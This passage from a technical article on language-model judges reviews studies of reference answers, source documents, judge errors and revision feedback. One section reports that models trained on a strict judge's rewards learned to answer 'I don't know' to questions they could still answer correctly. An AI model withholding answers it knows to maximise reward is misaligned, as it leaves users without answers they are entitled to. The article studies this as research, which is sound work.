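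People need to make the final decision about disputed references because most of the judge's objections may be wrong. Suppose 30 of 1,000 references are wrong. If the judge disputes 24 of those and 5% of the 970 correct ones (about 49), only a third of its objections are right. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), people settled disagreements between models and the existing labels on summaries. When GPT was the only model to disagree with a label, they agreed with GPT in 8% of cases on one dataset and 30% on another. An objection raised by several judges might be more reliable, provided the judges don't have the same gaps in knowledge.

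The list can also reveal faults in the grading program. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), OpenAI's o1 reviewed 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, along with their official answers. Human reviewers found about 30 of the questions invalid. The automatic grading was at fault in 28 of these, one question was ambiguous, and only one had a wrong answer key.

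Reviewers with little time should start with the answers that failed, because Feng and colleagues found that a mismatch with the reference is much less reliable than a match. Until the review is finished, the report can give the number of disputed references next to the score. If 700 of 1,000 answers match and 20 references are in dispute, the score will stay between 68% and 72% however the disputes are settled.

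### Telling a judge how to use the reference

References can also help a judge choose the better of two open-ended responses, where many good answers exist. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested this with 11 open-weight judges on five sets of human preferences, mostly using GPT-4o responses as references. With two older prompts that included a reference but little guidance, the judges agreed with people on 74.0% and 74.8% of pairs, compared with 72.3% and 72.5% for counterpart prompts without a reference. The reference alone therefore added only about two points.

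The new prompt, RefEval, tells the judge to check facts against the reference, compare how close each response comes to the reference in quality, and mark down extra content. It reached 79.1%, compared with 73.7% for a similar prompt without a reference. Weak judges gained most. Mistral-7B rose from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama-3.1-70B hardly changed, from 85.6% to 85.9%.

Penalising extra content can lower the scores of good responses in open-ended tasks, because they may include something the reference leaves out. Kumar and colleagues conclude from their experiments that a reference helps when it gives the only acceptable answer and harms when it is one of many acceptable outputs, such as a summary placed beside its source. RefEval's gains suggest that this harm isn't inevitable when the judge only has to choose between two responses.

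### What a model learns from its judge

When a judge supplies the reward in training, its mistakes can affect questions it never graded. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one, and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering had the higher expected reward only if the chance of acceptance was above one half.

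The judges without a reference estimated the probability that an answer was correct. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, a Qwen3.5-9B judge accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, including many wrong ones, and the models trained with it learned to answer everything. Yue and Vance therefore also tested a strict setting, raising the cut-off until the judge accepted only 35% of answers.

In one strict setup with 750 training questions, Llama correctly answered 12 about the capitals of former states, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave the answer a 0.96 probability of being correct and the cut-off was above 0.98. After training, Llama replied "I don't know" when asked for 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals it had named correctly before, such as those of Yugoslavia and South Vietnam. It still named nearly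 all the capitals of present-day states.

When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused to answer, so it hadn't lost the answers. They also confirmed that the few rejected answers had caused the refusals. They took a fixed copy of another judge's verdicts and changed only those on the 12 questions involved. Llama refused 31% of the former-state capitals it could previously give when all 12 answers were accepted, and 97% when all 12 were rejected.

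The table compares graders on questions from PopQA. True reward is the training reward recalculated with the truth and multiplied by 100.

| Grader | Known former-state capitals refused (Qwen, Llama) | True reward (Qwen, Llama) |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | 65.3, 80.7 |
| Answer key, string matching | 0%, 2% | 71.4, 83.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B with the reference | 0%, 0% | 72.6, 85.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, no reference | 0%, 0% | 72.8, 84.2 |
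| Qwen3.5-9B, no reference, usual cut-off | 0%, 0% | 65.5, 81.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, no reference, strict | 82%, 98% | 66.9, 69.0 |

The judge with the reference caused no loss of capitals, but it used the usual cut-off, so comparing it with the strict judge doesn't isolate the effect of the reference. It is fairer to compare it with the same judge at the same cut-off without the reference. That judge also caused no loss, but the models trained with it improved by at most one point over the untrained ones. The reference made the verdicts accurate enough to train on without a stricter cut-off. Sonnet did about as well without a reference, which fits Krumdick and colleagues' finding that a judge needs either a correct reference or the ability to answer the question itself.

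A majority vote of five judges, made equally strict, still taught the models to refuse to give 85% and 95% of the capitals, because the judges doubted the same answers. Ordinary monitoring of overall accuracy and refusal rate would miss the problem, because both were similar to those of models trained with equally strict random rejections.

On NQ-Open, string matching against the reference answers rejected 37–39% of correct answers. Four of the six Qwen models trained with string matching ended up replying "I don't know" to every question, as did one of the two trained with the judge that was given the reference.

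Correct verdicts had much less influence on new questions than systematic mistakes did. Yue and Vance followed individual questions through training runs graded by the answer key, by Sonnet, and by the judge with the reference. Of every 100 answers to new questions, 1.5 to 2.0 changed from wrong to right, and 1.1 to 1.5 changed from right to wrong. Some answers also changed when the model trained on the majority vote of its own earlier answers, with no outside knowledge. After allowing for those changes, the net gain per 100 answers was 0.4 with the key, 0.8 with Sonnet, and 1.2 with the judge that had the reference.

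The likely reason is that a reward can only favour answers the model already gives, and the model can't consult the grader when it answers a new question. The model can learn from its rewards to avoid a whole type of question, but being rewarded for one correct fact barely helps it get the next one right. Yue and Vance tested only short factual questions and small models that they deliberately kept close to their untrained versions, so training that changes the model more might transfer more of the grader's knowledge.

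## Experiments that change which text the judge sees

In the earlier example about adding a storey to a house, a judge found the mistake only when it was given the passages that contain a price range. Human annotators had also marked the answer as contradicting its source. Kumar and colleagues use this case to introduce a series of experiments from October 2026 that changed only the text given to the judge with each answer.

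Kumar and colleagues mostly gave judges true texts, unlike the false ones used in the swapped-reference experiments, and measured which text a judge needs and how much of it. They used seven public datasets and ran their main judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, three times on each item. Even without the source, this judge usually had a list of the kinds of error to look for, so the comparison doesn't depend on an unusually weak prompt.

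Before each round of experiments, the researchers wrote down predictions with numerical thresholds. Of the 81 predictions they tested, 50 went in the predicted direction and 32 met their thresholds. Most of the numerical predictions they had derived from theory failed, so the measurements deserve more trust than the theory. They kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't yet check when they wrote them.

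### With and without the source

The cleanest comparison uses 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, 100 from each of its eleven datasets. Each claim has a human label, so scoring the judges didn't require interpreting their comments. Three judges had balanced accuracies between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source document, only a little better than guessing, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

The judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Opus, which costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini at list prices, had the best score without the document. Even the worst judge with the document beat that score by about 19 points. We would expect a gap like this from the same-input argument.

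With the document, Gemini wrongly flagged 15% of supported claims, down from 43% without it. Its balanced accuracy implies that it also caught about 74% of unsupported claims, up from about 58%.

Kumar and colleagues also tested the three judges on RAGTruth, a dataset in which annotators marked the exact words that were wrong in retrieval systems' answers. The judges quoted the text they objected to, and a program measured how much the quotations overlapped with the marked words.

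| Judge | F1 without the source | F1 with the source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.193 | 0.336 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.185 | 0.379 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.217 | 0.476 |

Gemini did better with the source than Opus did without it. But the choice of judge mattered much more when both had the source, as Opus's lead over Gemini grew from 0.02 to 0.14.

It is less clear that the source helps a judge find more errors. In a larger RAGTruth test with 562 marked errors, Kumar and colleagues had to decide whether each of Gemini's complaints referred to a marked error. When a small language model made that decision, Gemini found 65% of the errors without the source and 91% with it. When they instead checked whether the complaint quoted some of the marked words, Gemini found 95% without the source and 92% with it.

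A judge can satisfy the quotation rule by quoting most of the answer. Judges without the source came close to doing this, flagging 73–80% of the text in answers that had no errors. The language model's decisions are therefore probably more accurate than the rule. In a sample of those decisions, a second model agreed with 92% for the judge without the source and 96% for the judge with it, but no person checked them.

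The evidence for the drop in false alarms is stronger. On FRANK, a set of news summaries with labelled sentences, Gemini without the article flagged 93% of the sentences with errors but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 84% of the sentences with errors and 31% of the correct ones. In this case, the article didn't help Gemini find errors, but it stopped Gemini from flagging most correct sentences.

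The effect of adding a source also depends on where the evidence of an error lies. Kumar and colleagues sorted 49 kinds of error by how much a reader needs information from outside the answer to recognise them. Adding the source lowered the share of errors the judge found by an average of 10 points when the errors were visible in the answer itself, and raised it by 21 points when only the source could reveal them. In translations from English into German and Russian, seeing the English sentence lowered the share by 7 to 11 points. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the English sentence drew the judge's attention away from the wording of the translation.

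On another dataset, HaluEval, giving the judge the source raised balanced accuracy on summaries only from 0.689 to 0.700. The judge apparently couldn't use the evidence in a text of that length.

### A reference summary in place of the article

FRANK also includes a human-written reference summary for each article. Many evaluation pipelines already store such references, so evaluators may be tempted to use them in place of a long source. Kumar and colleagues gave Gemini the article, the reference summary, both or neither, and asked it to find errors in other summaries of the same article. The share of sentences with errors flagged using the reference alone is calculated from the other figures.

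| Text shown with the summary | Sentences with errors flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

The judge did no better with the reference alone than with no text to check against. It did worse with both the article and the reference than with the article alone, because it again flagged most of the correct sentences, even though the article supported them.

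Suppose an article reports that a museum has reopened, that repairs cost two million euros, and that admission will stay free. The reference summary mentions the reopening and the cost, while another summary mentions the reopening and the free admission. Both are faithful to the article, but a judge that compares the other summary only with the reference will find no support for free admission.

In symbols, let $D$ be the article, $R$ a faithful reference summary and $s$ a sentence to check. Since $D \models R$, anything that follows from the reference also follows from the article:

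$$R \models s \;\Rightarrow\; D \models s.$$

A reference summary leaves things out, so it can confirm that a sentence is supported but can't show that a sentence is unsupported. A judge that treats the summary as all the evidence will flag some supported sentences as unsupported.

This explains why the reference is a poor substitute for the article, but not why it does harm when the article is also there. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge compares the two short summaries because this takes less work than searching the article for a passage that may not exist, but they did not test this explanation. The instructions may also matter, since the gains that Shi and colleagues found came mostly from telling judges how to use a reference.

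The finding comes from one dataset and one judge, but it was stable across two further runs. These gave 0.555 and 0.551 when the judge saw the reference alone, and 0.619 and 0.627 when it saw both texts.

### When there is only one acceptable answer

The result reversed on HaluEval's short questions, each of which has a single correct answer. On 500 pairs of correct and wrong answers, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 when it was given only the question and the answer. It was 0.852 when the judge was also given a passage containing the relevant knowledge, and 0.919 when it was given the reference answer instead of the passage. With both texts, accuracy was about 0.90, slightly lower than with the reference alone.

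If only one answer is acceptable, the judge can reject any answer that differs in meaning from the reference. The judge also has less work to do with a reference answer than with a passage, because the reference states the conclusion and the judge doesn't have to combine facts from the passage to reach it.

Part of the reference's advantage comes from the test's design. The correct answers repeated the reference, so they were easy to pass, and the judge wrongly failed only 4% of them. A fairer comparison is the share of wrong answers the judge caught, which was 88% with the reference and 85% with the passage.

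HaluEval may also not represent ordinary errors well. Kumar and colleagues expected the judge to do worse when they removed the question as well as the passage, but its balanced accuracy rose from 0.645 to 0.790. This implies that it caught about 78% of the wrong answers without seeing either text. The wrong answers probably look different from the correct ones, as other evidence about HaluEval's deliberately written errors also suggests.

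Kumar and colleagues also suggest that the rise may have occurred because the judge, when given the question, generated its own answer and used it as a reference. The judge wrongly flagged 54% of correct answers when the prompt included the question and 20% when it didn't. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

Even a short question can have acceptable answers besides the reference. While developing their grader, Feng and colleagues collected 26 answers that a dataset's reference-based labels marked incorrect but human fact-checkers judged correct. Judges given only the references scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1 on average, while judges also given retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78. The references were too narrow, just as one news summary is too narrow to test another. The check depends on whether the stored text covers every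 acceptable answer, and the length of the answer is only a rough guide to that.

### Do more references help?

Shi and colleagues' results appear to contradict the FRANK finding, because a reference also helped their judges evaluate summaries. On InstruSum, which tests summaries written to a user's instructions, their prompt with a reference raised 11 judges' average agreement with people from 71.0% to 74.5%. GPT-4o did not improve, scoring 81.0% without a reference and 80.7% with one it had written itself.

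These judges chose the better of two summaries. If both summaries contain faithful details that the reference leaves out, a judge may penalize both and still choose correctly. On FRANK, each of those details could cause a false alarm. A reference also helped when Shi and colleagues had judges rate single summaries from 1 to 5, but they then compared the ratings to determine which summary won. A reference can therefore help a judge rank summaries even if it isn't a sound basis for calling a particular sentence unsupported.

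Several references should cover more of the acceptable answers than one, but the evidence that this helps judges is mixed. Shi and colleagues had judges compare each pair of responses with several references, one at a time, and took a majority vote. Average agreement with people over four datasets rose only from 78.2% to 78.9%. When judges instead saw three references in a single prompt and were asked for the best match with any of them, agreement was 74.8%, lower than with one reference. The prompts were also worded differently, so the extra references may not fully explain the difference.

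*MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) collects open-ended medical questions. Many have two or more answers written by medical professionals, because valid answers can differ in content as well as wording. On the English questions, the best language-model judges' scores correlated only weakly with the experts' ratings, at about 0.4 averaged over three measures of correlation, but ROUGE never exceeded 0.26. These figures don't isolate the effect of the extra answers.

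People's summaries of the same text differ a great deal. *References Matter* (2025) compared human summaries with other people's summaries of the same documents and found that they averaged only 25 to 29 on ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score from 0 to 100. When the researchers drew a different reference for each document, word-overlap scores often ranked the summarisation systems in a different order. On one dataset, a version of ROUGE needed 5 to 10 references to produce rankings as stable as BERTScore, which compares meaning, produced with one. These results are for older metrics. A language-model judge should cope better with differences in wording, but it has no such advantage when two summaries select different facts.

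### Wrong documents and extra documents

A judge may also receive the wrong source, for instance when retrieval fails. Kumar and colleagues tested this on RAGTruth by giving Gemini a document of similar length that belonged to another question. The false-alarm figures are per error-free answer and summed over all three runs, which is partly why they are so high.

| Source shown | Marked errors found | False alarms per error-free answer |
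|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 12.4 |
| Another question's document | 76% | 20.9 |
| The right document | 92% | 7.5 |

With the wrong document, the judge caught more errors because it flagged more problems overall, and some of them happened to be real. The document contained no information about the errors. A team that measured only the share of errors found would mistakenly conclude that the wrong document had improved the judge.

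Irrelevant text also made models less accurate at answering questions. Without any supporting text, Llama-3.1-8B answered 32% of the HaluEval questions correctly and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 45%. Both fell to 20% when given the text for a different question, and they reached 93% and 95% with the right text. Retrieving the wrong text can therefore make both the answer and the judge's check of it less accurate.

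Extra documents hurt the judge's performance much less, as long as the right one was among them. When Kumar and colleagues added two, five or ten irrelevant documents, the share of errors the judge found fell from 92% to 90%, 89% and 87%, respectively.

Smaller models can lose far more accuracy. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models whether evidence supported or refuted a claim. They surrounded the evidence with text from Wikipedia's llama article, varied the prompt's total length from about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, and moved the evidence from the start of the prompt to the end in eleven steps. Accuracy generally fell as the prompt grew and was usually lower when the evidence was in the middle.

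On the FEVEROUS dataset, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy was 62% with the claim alone and 82% with the evidence and no filler. With the evidence in the middle of the longest prompt, accuracy fell to 52%, lower than with no evidence. Accuracy varied much less for the larger and newer Qwen3-32B, which scored 82% with the evidence and no filler and between 76% and 83% with the evidence in the middle, depending on the prompt's length.

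These models are weaker than current frontier judges, and the smallest did worst. Still, the results suggest that the small loss Kumar and colleagues found from adding ten documents may not generalize, especially to cheap judges given long prompts.

Giving the judge only the right evidence was sometimes not enough either. On HOVER, the hardest of the three datasets that Bernardelle and colleagues used, the evidence raised accuracy by only 1 to 10 points, and no model got above 65%.

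### How much of the source is enough?

If a judge needs only the relevant passage, an excerpt should do nearly as well as the whole source. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 166 RAGTruth answers. For each claim, they selected the three closest sentences in the source, which together made up 11% of the text. The judge found 90.8% of the marked errors with these sentences and 92.7% with the full source. False alarms rose from 3.36 per error-free answer with the full source to 3.73 with the excerpts.

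The 98% by itself is weak evidence for the excerpt, because the judge still found 87.0% of the errors when it saw the source without those sentences. But its false alarms nearly tripled, since without the supporting sentences it flagged claims whether they were right or wrong. The small rise in false alarms with the excerpt is therefore better evidence that the excerpt contained most of what the judge needed.

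An excerpt may also leave out the sentence that matters. *Knowing What's Missing* covers a related problem, in which a model must decide whether a set of passages contains enough information to answer a question.

*Knowing What's Missing* (2025) creates insufficient sets of passages by removing the ones that support the answer. But GPT-4o could answer over half the questions in two of the datasets, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, without the passages. The paper excludes such questions because a model might judge the remaining passages sufficient after filling the gap from memory.

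Leaving a sentence out of the excerpt can therefore lead to opposite mistakes. Kumar and colleagues' judge raised more false alarms, while a judge that learned the missing fact in training may pass a claim that the excerpt doesn't support. Peisakhovsky and colleagues saw judges pass unsupported claims in this way even when given the full source.

Numbering the source's sentences and requiring the judge to cite them for every complaint cut false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 and reduced the errors found by only half a point. Asking the judge to restate the source before judging did not help, and on HaluEval's summaries it lowered balanced accuracy from 0.700 to 0.665, although most of the restatements were accurate.

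### Replacing the judge with an entailment model

Kumar and colleagues also gave the source to a small entailment model. A program used the model's estimates to link each claim in an answer to the source sentences that supported or contradicted it, then searched for patterns such as a claim with no support.

On 390 RAGTruth answers, this entailment system found 92.7% of the marked errors and Gemini found 91.5%. It also raised fewer false alarms, 5.6 per error-free answer against Gemini's 7.5. Gemini was better on question answering but worse on texts written from structured data.

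Much of the error detection depended on the links between claims and evidence. When Kumar and colleagues used the entailment model on its own, it found only 64% of the errors. Its median score for whether a claim followed from the source was 0.986 for claims with a marked error and 0.995 for error-free claims, which leaves very little room to tell them apart.

The system failed on summaries that paraphrase their source. On 200 pairs from HaluEval, it flagged 96% of the bad summaries and 92% of the good ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.52. On LLM-AggreFact it scored 0.621, well below Gemini's 0.795 with the same documents. So a small model can replace a language-model judge where answers stay close to the wording of the source, but this one flagged most rewording as unsupported.

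### What happens when a system acts on the verdicts

Some systems send a judge's criticisms back to the model that wrote the answer and ask it to revise. To measure the effect, Kumar and colleagues used IFEval, a set of requests with constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required keyword. Two small models wrote 1,080 responses, Gemini commented on them, and each model revised its own work. A program, rather than a judge, then counted the constraints that the revised responses met.

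In one version Gemini saw only the response, and in another it also saw the request and its constraints. For comparison, the models also revised their responses with no comments, and with an exact report from the checking program. Kumar and colleagues ran similar tests on HaluEval questions, where the uninformed judge saw the question but not the supporting passage, and on GSM8K arithmetic problems, where it saw the solution but not the problem.

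| Feedback before revision | IFEval constraints met | HaluEval answers correct | GSM8K solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Judge without the task or source | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Judge with the task or source | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Only told to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Report from the checking program | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On IFEval, the uninformed judge's comments led to worse revisions than no comments. Models told to revise without comments fixed 98 constraints and broke 56. With the judge's comments, they fixed 90 and broke 331. The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of the broken constraints, and the models broke the other 146 while trying to fix something else. In a smaller test with repeated revision, the share of constraints met fell from 85% to 73%, then to 71% and 68%.

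Because a real judge would normally see the user's request, Kumar and colleagues also ran a less extreme version in which the judge saw the request but not the constraints, as if these were in a separate system prompt. The share of constraints met still fell by 8 points. But in another test, a judge that saw a random 63% of the constraints produced a gain of 4.2 points, almost as much as the 4.8 points from a judge that saw them all.

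The other two datasets give weaker evidence against the uninformed judge. On HaluEval, the judge did about as much harm as just telling the model to revise. On GSM8K, the judge's effect could have been due to chance. Just telling the model to revise was by far the most damaging there, and made 69 of 265 correct solutions wrong. Kumar and colleagues think that a model can recheck a word limit by rereading the request, but has nothing new to consult after finishing a calculation, so it changes answers that were already right.

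Repeating the tests with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge showed how much the choice of judge can matter when the judge sees the right text. Without the task or source, Haiku's comments lowered the results on all three datasets, as Gemini's had. When Haiku saw the task or source, its comments raised the results by 7 points on IFEval, 16 on HaluEval and 6 on GSM8K. On the same items, Gemini's comments had raised the results by 5 points on IFEval and 1 on HaluEval but lowered them by 2 on GSM8K, where most of its complaints were wrong even though it was shown the math problem.
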